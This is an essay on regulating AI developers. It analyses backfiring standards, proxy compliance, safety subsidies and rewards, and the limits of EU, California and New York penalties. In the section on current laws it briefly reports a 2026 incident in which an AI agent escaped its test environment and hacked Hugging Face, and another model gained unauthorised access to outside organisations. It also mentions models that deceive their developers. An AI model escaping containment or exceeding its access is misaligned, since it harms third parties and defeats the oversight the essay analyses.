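| 0.5 for the developer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.5 |
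| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

Under the last rule, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Left alone, each invests too little because it pays the full cost of its safety work and gets half the benefit. Both would gain if each contributed 0.5, but the downstream firm couldn't credibly promise to do so. Once the developer had contributed its share, the downstream firm would do better by adding only 0.25, and the developer knows this in advance. The law makes the promise credible. A strict standard for the product alone also improves safety, but nearly all the cost falls on the downstream firm, which would leave the market if the standard were above 0.75 and the developer didn't help.

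Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game with quadratic costs where the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, some weak downstream standard backfires. Letting the companies bargain over how to split the revenue doesn't prevent this. But in those simulations, only a narrow range of standards backfired and the loss of safety was modest, while a wider range benefited both companies. Standards on the developer alone never backfired.

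Laufer and colleagues treat the standard as binding. Suppose instead that the downstream firm in the basic example can violate it and risk an expected fine of 0.01, or 1 per cent of the revenue the product would earn without regulation. With a standard of 0.45, this small fine is enough to reduce safety from 0.5 to 0.45, and a larger fine would not help. With a standard of 0.7, the same fine raises safety to 0.7, because the downstream firm would rather pay the fine than do all the safety work itself, so the developer contributes 0.35 to keep the product compliant. The harm in this example comes from the weak standard, and a strict standard with light enforcement works much better than a weak one with heavy enforcement.

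Competition could also change the result. Laufer and colleagues think that competition between developers might reduce backfiring, because downstream firms would prefer a developer that had already invested enough in safety. They leave open what happens when downstream firms compete with one another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a market where one provider offers its model to several competing firms. Only those firms bear the costs of unsafe behaviour, and the provider isn't liable for accidents, but it still invests in safety because this can raise its profits.

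Nobody has yet observed the backfiring effect in AI. Laufer and colleagues offer parallels from other industries, including Amazon's use of delivery contractors. Investigations documented fatal crashes involving these contractors and strict policies that pressured them. Amazon argues that the contractors are responsible for such incidents. The case shows how a company can leave safety duties to the firms it works with, but it isn't evidence that a weak rule made deliveries more dangerous than no rule would have.

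### Higher penalties without independent audits

The downstream firm can also be a customer that monitors the developer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that sells an AI system to a deployer, an organisation that uses it. The vendor decides how easy the system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor it. A regulator can penalise the vendor only if an audit or the deployer's monitoring produces usable evidence.

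The vendor makes its system just auditable enough to meet buyers' minimum requirements, because going further would cost money and produce more evidence against the vendor. A deployer that would find it expensive to switch vendors also monitors less, because it can't do much about what it finds. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome "proxy compliance", meaning that the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

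In their example, the system has a 60 per cent chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing, and the best policy for society would reduce this to zero. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it by only 23 percentage points. Making it easier to switch vendors increases the reduction to 33 points.

Raising the penalty also helps, but not very efficiently, because a penalty matters only to the extent that someone can prove the violation, and the vendor controls much of the proof. Solving their equations with the penalty doubled gives a reduction of about 41 points. Eliminating the harm would take a penalty 3.3 times its original size, or about 12 times if buyers required only a quarter as much auditability, which may well exceed the sanction cap.

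Independent audits achieve the same thing without a higher penalty. In the example, they would have to raise the chance of obtaining evidence by about 42 percentage points. Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become a formality, in which case they add very little. Required incident reports can also help, if they reach the regulator in a form it can act on.

Unlike the weak downstream standard, higher penalties never make the system less safe in this model. The deployer monitors less as the vendor does more, because there is less harm left to find, but this only partly offsets the improvement. However, a regulator might raise penalties, see vendors' paperwork in good order, and wrongly assume that the problem is solved.

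### When to stop at the threshold

The earlier advice to raise detection until firms comply and then stop assumes that a violation stays the same after the regulator finds it, and that one firm is responsible for a product's safety. When firms can redesign their conduct, the regulator should still stop raising detection once they fully comply, but it has more reason not to stop before then. When two firms share responsibility, no amount of inspection will correct a standard that is too weak or applies to the wrong firm.

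All three models are theoretical. Laufer and colleagues say their model shows that certain outcomes can arise, and warn against reading its results as direct policy advice. Burnat and Davidson didn't fit their numbers to any real market. A regulator would therefore have to find out which of these situations it was in.

To recognise persistent redesign, the regulator would need to know whether firms it had sanctioned were soon doing similar harm in a new form. Case counts alone can't show this, since they also rise when better detection uncovers old violations. The regulator would also need a separate measure of harm, like the one Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak got from mystery shoppers. If cases rose for several years while measured harm stayed flat, the regulator would have good reason to suspect its enforcement was below the threshold.

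To recognise a weak downstream standard, the regulator would have to test both the general-purpose model and the finished product, before and after the rule takes effect. Products that only just meet the standard are a warning sign, because in Laufer and colleagues' model a standard backfires only when the downstream firm does the bare minimum. But products also cluster at the minimum when a standard is working well. The harmful case differs in that the finished products are less safe than they were before the rule.

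For proxy compliance, the most useful comparison is between a vendor's reported results and an independent tester's results on the same system. Burnat and Davidson expect the gap between the two to narrow as outside testers gain access. They also suggest looking at how often deployers evaluate systems after buying them and how often they change vendors. A regulator without independent access to the system will have trouble comparing the two sets of results, but probably has the most to gain from doing so.

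## Paying firms to be safe

A regulator that can't inspect more often or raise the sanction can still get firms to comply by paying them. Png's subsidy went to every firm in the market, including violators, so it didn't affect whether firms complied. A safety subsidy S does, because a violator can lose it. The required size of S depends on how likely a violator is to lose it.

### What the subsidy has to be

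Suppose again that 80 firms gain $2 million each from violating and 20 gain $6 million each. The chance of detection is 10 per cent and the sanction is $20 million, so the expected sanction is $2 million. Only the 80 low-gain firms comply.

If the regulator pays only firms that prove they are safe, a violator never gets the money. A firm then complies if pF + S ≥ G, so the subsidy S must be at least $4 million. If the regulator instead pays every firm it hasn't caught, a violator loses the subsidy only one time in ten, so the condition becomes p(F + S) ≥ G and S must be at least $40 million.

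The regulator could also pay only the firms it inspects and finds safe. The subsidy would again have to be $40 million, but only ten firms a year would receive it.

| Who gets the subsidy | Subsidy needed | Firms paid each year | Total paid each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that prove they are safe | $4 million | 100 | $400 million |
| Firms that inspectors visit and find safe | $40 million | 10 | $400 million |
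| Firms that inspectors haven't caught | $40 million | 100 | $4 billion |

The first arrangement makes sense only if proof of safety is cheap. A full inspection costs $1 million per firm in this example, so inspecting all 100 firms before paying them would cost the regulator $100 million. Those inspections would also catch every violator, so the $20 million sanction would deter them all without a subsidy. The firms therefore have to supply the proof themselves, in a form that an unsafe firm couldn't fake.

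The second arrangement avoids this problem, but the regulator must choose exactly ten firms in advance. If it decided separately for each firm whether to inspect, it might by chance have to pay far more than ten. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) points out that firms will discount a promised reward if they doubt that the government has the money to pay it. Firms that dislike risk will also value a one in ten chance of $40 million at less than $4 million.

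### Subsidies compared with inspections

Paying all 100 firms $4 million each costs $400 million a year, and $320 million of that goes to firms that already complied. Raising detection from 10 to 30 per cent deters the same 20 violators for $20 million. The regulator could try to pay only the 20 high-gain firms, for $80 million, but every low-gain firm would then have a reason to claim that safety was expensive for it too. Extra inspections of only the high-gain firms would cost $4 million.

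Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest explain why rewards become expensive when most firms comply. A reward and a fine of the same size give a firm the same incentive, but the government pays the reward when the firm complies and imposes the fine when it doesn't. If each reward costs as much to administer as each fine and nobody makes mistakes, rewards are cheaper only when fewer than half of firms comply.

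The government can also use the same threat many times. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest imagine a dictator with a single bullet who threatens one citizen after another. Each gives in, so the dictator still has the bullet for the next. A regulator that could afford to prosecute only one developer might similarly deter several, provided they knew the order in which it would threaten them and didn't act together. With subsidies, in contrast, the government has to pay every firm that complies.

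However, the $400 million is a transfer, so society loses only what it costs to raise the money. If taxes did no damage to the economy, the subsidy would be better than spending $20 million on inspections. The subsidy and the inspections are about equal if each dollar of tax costs society an extra 5 cents. If the extra cost is above 10 cents, the subsidy costs society more than the $40 million it gains from deterring the high-gain firms.

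A low sanction cap also favours subsidies. With a $20 million sanction, one more percentage point of detection costs $1 million and lets the regulator cut total subsidies by $20 million. With a $5 million sanction, the same point cuts them by only $5 million. Replacing subsidies with inspections is then worthwhile only if raising a dollar of tax costs society more than about 25 cents. Even if detection were certain, a $5 million sanction would leave the high-gain firms $1 million short of the threshold, and a subsidy would have to make up the difference.

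Frequent false alarms have a similar effect. When the false-alarm rate is half the detection rate, as in the earlier example, deterring the high-gain firms by inspection costs as much as it saves. Raising detection from 20 to 60 per cent increases false alarms from eight a year to 30. If the regulator instead keeps detection at 20 per cent and pays $4 million for proof of safety, there are only ten false alarms a year. The subsidy is then the better choice if a dollar of tax costs society at most a little under 10 cents.

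This assumes that the proof is more reliable than the inspections. If safe firms pass the test for the subsidy 90 per cent of the time and unsafe firms pass it 20 per cent of the time, complying raises a firm's chance of payment by only 70 percentage points, so the subsidy has to rise to about $5.7 million. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that mistakes weaken the incentives from rewards and fines equally. But when most firms comply, more frequent mistakes make fines more expensive to use relative to rewards, because most of the mistakes then affect compliant firms.

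Subsidies are also useful when the regulator doesn't know what it can reasonably require of each firm. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, argue that fines would then impoverish the people the law requires to do the most, and they expect rewards to become more common as work becomes more specialised. A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a standard test, but it makes little sense to fine every developer that fails to invent a better one. Subsidies therefore suit safety research better than they suit routine testing.

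Subsidies also attract firms into the market. A developer whose product would otherwise lose $3 million a year could stay in business on a subsidy of $4 million a year. That might be good if other people benefit from its work, but a developer can meet every safety rule and still do some harm. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest cite the economist Donald Wittman's rule of thumb, which is to reward activities that benefit others and penalise those that harm them.

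### Rewards in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments*, by Han and colleagues, compares rewards with the sanctions described earlier, in which a safe firm slows itself somewhat to punish an unsafe rival. A safe firm can reward another safe firm by speeding it up, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge, but this also slows the firm giving the reward.

A reward works only if it speeds up the recipient by more than it slows the giver. Suppose skipping precautions makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, and two safe firms reward each other enough that both move at 2.5 times normal speed. Firms that give rewards then do better than unsafe firms at risks above 44 per cent, while safe firms that get no rewards do so only above 78 per cent. Sanctions can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the violator. In the dilemma zone, Han and colleagues found that sanctions usually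 reduced unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient even more.

Rewards are weaker partly because some safe firms accept help but give none. They do better than the firms that help them and gradually replace them, but then lose to unsafe firms. When the risk is low, this process returns firms to fast development, so rewards don't cause overregulation as sanctions do. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may work better when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

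This conclusion may not carry over to government subsidies, because taxpayers fund them and firms can't avoid contributing by copying their rivals. Suppose a government pays each safe firm S per round in a race for a prize worth 100 per round. If we again ignore sales and the cost of precautions, firms settle on safety when

50 + 2S > 225 × (1 − r),

where r is the risk of disaster. Without a subsidy, that means risks above 78 per cent. A subsidy of 20 lowers the threshold to 60 per cent, and a subsidy of 50 lowers it to 33 per cent, where society also begins to prefer safety. A subsidy of 65 lowers it to 20 per cent, so firms would give up risks that society would accept.

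The right subsidy would be very expensive, because paying two firms 50 each per round for 100 rounds costs as much as the whole prize. A government could pay less once all firms were safe, because a firm racing a safe rival gains less by cutting corners. At a risk of 60 per cent, cutting corners gains such a firm only 10 per round, so a subsidy slightly above 10 would keep it safe.

### Paying for safety work

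A government can also pay part of the cost of safety work instead of rewarding the result. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, firms that use a provider's language model, such as travel agencies, can reduce accidents, such as bad advice to customers, by buying more data for safety training. Each firm adds data until its model has had

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

units in total, unless the provider has already supplied more. Here b measures how much accidents cost, A how strongly the firm's profits respond to its costs, λ the price of data, and β how quickly more data reduces accidents.

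Fines for accidents raise b and subsidies lower λ. If β is 1, doubling b or halving λ leads the firm to use about 41 per cent more data. But fines reduce profits and may discourage firms from using AI at all, while subsidies increase profits. A firm that would have spent $10 million on safety data buys $14.1 million worth when the government pays half. The government spends $7.1 million to get $4.1 million of extra safety data.

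The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. If the travel agencies are already buying safety data, subsidising the provider may achieve nothing, because the agencies buy less as the provider does more. The government should then subsidise the agencies. If the agencies rely entirely on the provider, the government should subsidise the provider, whose work benefits every customer. It could recover some of this money by taxing the companies that benefit.

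This analysis assumes that the firms are identical, so it can't show how much of a subsidy would go to firms that would have been safe without it. It also leaves out catastrophic risks.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers what happens when a government subsidises computing power for one of several developers competing to build a dangerous technology. The developers differ in how safety-conscious they are, meaning how hard they believe safety is to achieve. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually makes everyone safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes everyone less safe. A government that backed the developer with the best safety record could therefore increase the danger if the runner-up were nearly as careful.

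A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as low as the government likes. But the government would then be choosing the winner of the race, and would need to be very sure of its choice.

### Whether rewards beat punishments

In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ask which incentives leave society best off after it has paid for them. In one of their games, each person can pay a cost c to give someone else a larger benefit b. An institution spends θ either to reward each person who contributes or to punish each person who doesn't. A reward adds aθ to the recipient's payoff, so a is below 1 if some of the value is lost.

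In that case the best reward is either zero or, if people strongly tend to copy whoever is doing better, close to

(c + b/(N − 1))/a,

where N is the number of people. With 100 people, a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and a = 0.8, this is about 1.28. It just cancels what a person gains by not contributing, so it plays the same role as the deterrence threshold. If people respond too weakly, the institution does best to pay nothing.

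Nguyen and colleagues find that rewards usually produce more welfare than punishments. With 100 people and equally efficient incentives, this holds as long as each dollar the institution spends changes the target's payoff by at least 9 cents. The best level of punishment was often zero, and they had to make the benefit of contributing 25 times the cost to find an exception.

This result supports subsidies less than it seems to. Punishment in the paper's model destroys what the offender loses, so the result applies better to an order to withdraw an AI model than to a fine. The calculation also covers only the period when some people contribute and others don't, so it leaves out what the institution would pay once everyone contributes. For the 100 firms, that is the whole $400 million a year.

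*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared bonuses with fines in a laboratory inspection game, where an authority decides whether each inspection is worth its cost. Standard theory predicts that fines will reduce violations in this game and bonuses for compliance will increase them.

The earlier example shows why bonuses might backfire. An inspection cost $1 million, catching a violation prevented $10 million of harm, and 10 per cent of firms violated the rules. If the regulator also had to pay $1 million to each firm it found compliant, it would be less willing to inspect, and violations would rise to 18 per cent. If it could instead keep the $20 million fines, it would be more willing to inspect, and violations would fall to about 3 per cent.

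In the experiment, fines deterred violations, while bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts. This suggests bonuses may do less damage than the theory implies, but it gives a regulator no reason to prefer them to fines. A regulator can also avoid the problem by committing to an inspection rate in advance or by paying the bonuses from a separate budget.

### Paying developers to warn others

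Governments may also want to reward developers for reporting dangers. If a developer finds that its model can break into widely used software, it can warn the software's maintainers so that they fix the flaws. But a public warning may reveal to competitors that the developer is ahead.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem. In the main example, the developer finds evidence of a dangerous capability one time in five. A warning then reduces the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but if the rival responds by speeding up its research, the chance rises by 4. The table shows what happens as the government increases the reward for a warning. The rewards are in the model's own units, in which the developer loses 25 if there is an accident.

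| Reward for a warning | Dangerous findings that developers report | Warnings that make the rival speed up | Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 13% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 26% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

The best reward is 1.725. If the reward is above 4.2, society would be safer if nobody could issue public warnings. A regulator that counted only the warnings would miss this, because their number keeps rising with the reward.

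Without a reward, a developer issues a warning only if it expects the warning to reduce its own risk of an accident, after allowing for the rival's response. Since both firms face the same accident in this model, voluntary warnings always make everyone safer. A large reward can persuade developers to issue warnings that don't reduce the risk. The more a developer would lose in an accident, the less reason there is to reward it for warnings. In the example, the best reward falls to zero if the developer's loss from an accident is 140 or more, instead of 25.

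Ding finds that a confidential channel works much better than a larger reward. Suppose the reward is 3.25 and developers can also report privately to people who can fix the problem. A private report reduces the risk by 2 points instead of 3. Some of the most advanced developers then report privately, and the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61 to 8 per cent. The reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large.

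Nobody has yet measured this effect. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding notes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. The announcement also described the model's performance, so a rival didn't have to infer progress from the warning alone.

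### Rewards other than cash

Some rewards need little or no public money. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes rewarding companies that lead on safety with priority in government procurement, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research. Arbel argues that such rewards are politically easier than mandates in the United States and could help develop the safety standards that later laws would need.

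Procurement is probably the most powerful of these. If government contracts earned AI firms $400 million a year in profits, and the government gave them only to firms that proved they were safe, eligibility would be worth an average of $4 million a year to each of the 100 firms, which is enough to deter the high-gain firms. The government would have bought many of these services anyway, so the main drawback would be any higher prices or worse products that resulted from excluding some suppliers. But contracts aren't spread evenly, and losing eligibility wouldn't deter a developer that sells nothing to the government.

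Faster approval could be especially attractive to firms in a race. It may cost the regulator little, but it can weaken deterrence if it means fewer checks. If a firm on the fast track faced a 5 per cent chance of detection instead of 10, its expected sanction would fall by $1 million. A high-gain firm would then comply only if the earlier release were worth at least $5 million to it, instead of $4 million. A regulator could avoid this by reviewing safe firms' applications sooner but just as thoroughly.

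A safe harbour protects firms from some penalties if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues describe one that could give a lower penalty or immunity to firms that discover a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, except in some serious or bad-faith cases. A safe harbour costs the government little, but it benefits only firms that have violated a rule, so it has the same risks as the discounts for self-reporting discussed earlier. It also counts as a reward for disclosure in Ding's model, so making it more generous could provoke rivals.

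Arbel also proposes tax credits, both for safety research and for customers who buy certified systems. The customer credit would reach foreign developers that want to sell in the United States. The research credit would follow the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Arbel sees a similar need to influence how rich companies divide their resources. OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, but according to Arbel the team got only 1 or 2 per cent.

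The most serious objection, as Arbel acknowledges, is that safety research is hard to tell apart from work that makes a model more capable. Arbel replies that developers already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to build elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies. But a developer could claim the credit without an elaborate scheme by describing work it was already doing as safety research, and the government would have to audit these claims.

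Awards for safety are cheap, but the evidence for them is weak. Arbel points to a scheme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises workplaces that meet certain standards. Their injury rates are about 50 per cent below industry averages, but only workplaces that meet the standards can take part, so the figure doesn't show that recognition made them safer.

### What subsidies leave undone

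The firms that stay unsafe under a subsidy are those that gain most from violating the rules. The earlier example, with 100 firms whose gains are spread evenly from $0 to $10 million, shows how this group changes with the size of the subsidy. Each violation does $8 million of harm and has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, the sanction is $20 million, and the regulator pays only firms that prove they are safe. The last column assumes that each dollar of subsidy costs society 20 cents to raise.

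| Subsidy | Firms that still violate | Total paid each year | Paid to firms that complied anyway | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2 million | 60 | $80 million | $40 million | $84 million |
| $4 million | 40 | $240 million | $80 million | $112 million |
| $6 million | 20 | $480 million | $120 million | $84 million |
| $8 million | 0 | $800 million | $160 million | $0 |

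The best subsidy is $4 million, and it leaves 40 firms violating the rules. It also overpays most of the firms that comply because of it. A firm that gains $3 million from violating needs only $1 million on top of the expected sanction to comply, but gets $4 million. Raising detection to 37 per cent instead would leave 26 violators and benefit society by about $146 million, even if money for inspections cost as much to raise as money for subsidies.

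When gains are clustered, a subsidy that is slightly too small changes no firm's behavior. Paying $3.5 million to each firm that proved it was safe would leave all 20 high-gain firms violating the rules, and the $280 million would go to the 80 firms that already complied.

Subsidies become even less practical when a single firm has a great deal to gain. One of the ten developers in the first example saved $200 million by skipping tests. With 60 per cent detection and a $100 million sanction, that developer would need a subsidy of $140 million to comply, and paying the same to all ten would cost $1.4 billion. Raising the sanction to about $333 million would have the same effect at no cost to taxpayers, if the law allowed it and the developer could pay.

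A start-up may not be able to pay a fine large enough to deter it, but a subsidy would give it more to lose. Suppose it gains $6 million from a violation and has only $5 million that a regulator could take. If it also received $15 million a year until an inspector caught it in a violation, it would stand to lose $20 million, and a 30 per cent chance of detection would be enough to offset the gain. The regulator would still have to inspect, because if the chance of detection were only 10 per cent, the subsidy would have to be $55 million a year.

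## What current AI laws can detect and punish

The European Union and California both require leading AI developers to manage catastrophic risks, but they enforce their rules differently. EU officials can examine a model directly and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. California relies mostly on reports from developers and their employees, and its AI safety law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

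### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. All developers of these models must document them, and those whose models could do large-scale harm must also assess and reduce the risks. These duties began in 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules.

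In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, *Article 91* lets the Commission demand documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer complied, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for as much access as the developer gives its own employees. Inspectors can also make the developer switch off logs of their activity, so the developer can't learn which tests to prepare for. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months.

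The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Soares reported that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If both teams worked only on ten leading developers, each developer would get about seven people. But the teams have other work, and a July 2026 amendment to the Act added more. The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the company that made the underlying model. The amendment also delayed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models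 began on time.

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had each volunteered documents about the incidents, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In late November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

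The Act also may not cover what happened. Constantin reported that lawyers think its research exemption covers model testing. If they are right, a developer cannot be fined under these rules for carelessly testing an unreleased model, however many inspectors the AI Office hires.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 53* (2025), puts most duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

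SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect a developer or test its models. The state learns about violations from what developers publish, from reports by employees and members of the public, and from incident reports that developers must file within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, but only if their job includes managing the risk of safety incidents, though other state law may protect other employees.

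The duty to report incidents covers only three cases. The first is when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. The second is when an incident causes harm that the law calls catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The third is when a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it.

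California has used other powers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported a further allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". No court has ruled on these claims, but they show how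 hard it can be to detect violations when the developer holds the evidence.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

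### Federal control over releases

The US federal government has no comparable schedule of fines, but it has taken models off the market. A presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

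Withdrawing a model can cost a developer far more than a fine under SB 53. But a threat deters violations only if the developer knows how to avoid it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details about the framework. If a careful developer is as likely to lose its models as a careless one, the threat gives neither a reason to be more careful.

### Fines and the deterrence threshold

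The example below shows how likely detection would have to be for each sanction to reach the deterrence threshold for a large developer. It uses Anthropic's revenue because a securities filing made it public, and doesn't imply that Anthropic has broken any rule.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month. Suppose a new model would raise the revenue of a developer that size by 10 per cent, and a safety step would delay its release by half a month. Skipping the step would bring in an extra 5 per cent of one month's revenue, about $283 million. The developer would gain less than that, because serving customers costs money and some of the revenue would arrive later anyway.

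*Article 101* in the European Commission's text sets the EU's maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If every quarter of 2025 had matched it, annual turnover would have been $5.6 billion and the maximum fine $168 million. For 2026, the quarterly growth rates Fortune reported imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine about $1.5 billion.

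| Sanction | Most the developer could lose | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | certain detection is not enough |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | certain detection is not enough |
| EU fine based on 2025 turnover | $168 million | certain detection is not enough |
| EU fine based on 2026 turnover | $1.5 billion | 19% |
| EU fine if based on current revenue | $2.0 billion | 14% |

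Even if California caught the violation every time, the developer would pay $1 million and keep $282 million. One skipped step might break several provisions of SB 53, but it would take 283 separate violations to cancel the gain. The $1 million cap may still be large enough to enforce cheap duties, such as publishing a document, but it can't deter a firm from breaking an expensive promise in its own framework. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken such a promise legally if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

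The EU's cap is much larger, but it is based on an earlier year's revenue, so it lags when a firm grows fast. For a firm with steady revenue, 5 per cent of a month's revenue is about 0.42 per cent of annual turnover. With a maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the regulator needs a detection probability of about 14 per cent for the expected fine to match that amount. If the firm's current annual revenue is k times its revenue in the year that sets the cap, the required probability is about 14 per cent times k. When k is above 7.2, even certain detection is not enough. In the illustration, current revenue is about 12 times the 2025 figure.

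A slower case can reduce this problem. If the "preceding" year is the one before the Commission's decision, as it normally is in EU competition law, a fine in 2027 for a violation in 2026 would depend on 2026 turnover. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. However, a developer in a race may care much less about a fine several years away than about releasing a model this month. Delay can also reduce the fine if the firm's revenue has collapsed by the time the Commission decides.

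A developer shouldn't expect the maximum fine, either. The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider the gravity and length of the violation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission usually imposed a third of the maximum, the detection probability needed with 2026 turnover would rise from 19 to 56 per cent. Political pressure could also lower fines. Soares reported that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

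The caps also affect how much inspection is worth paying for. Each percentage point increase in the chance of detection adds $15 million to the expected sanction when the fine is $1.5 billion, but only $10,000 when it is $1 million. More inspectors could therefore make EU fines much more effective, but California would have to raise its cap first.

The two laws also give developers different incentives to be open with regulators. Article 101 applies the same 3 per cent maximum to a developer that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses inspectors access to a model, so hiding evidence can cost as much as the violation. Under SB 53, failing to report an incident costs at most $1 million. A developer might risk that penalty if it expected the report to lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

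### What a developer can lose besides a fine

Regulators can also stop a developer from selling a model. A Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence initially points to a violation.

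Suppose again that a new model would add 10 per cent to the developer's revenue. Blocking it for one month would cost the developer about $567 million, so a 50 per cent chance of a one-month block would cancel the $283 million gain. A three-month block would cost $1.7 billion, so a 17 per cent chance would be enough. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days. The same absence would cost a developer earning $17 billion a quarter about $880 million if the models brought in 25 per cent of its revenue, so a 32 per cent chance of it would be enough.

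These sanctions don't depend on last year's turnover, so a firm's growth doesn't weaken them. But unlike a fine, they deprive customers of the product, and a decision based on preliminary evidence is more likely to be mistaken. The EU would do less damage by reserving them for violations that could cause serious harm and using fines for the rest.

Lawsuits could also cost a developer more than SB 53's penalty. SB 53 caps only its own penalties, at $1 million, and leaves a developer's other legal duties in place. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes claims that go beyond a failure to follow a published framework. A developer may lose contracts with customers who no longer trust it, or find it harder to recruit.

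At a 30 per cent chance of detection, the fine and all these other losses would have to total about $940 million to deter the developer in the illustration. It's hard to say whether they would reach that amount. Liability usually follows harm, so it may do little to deter a violation that the developer expects to be harmless. Reputation does little to protect people who aren't customers.

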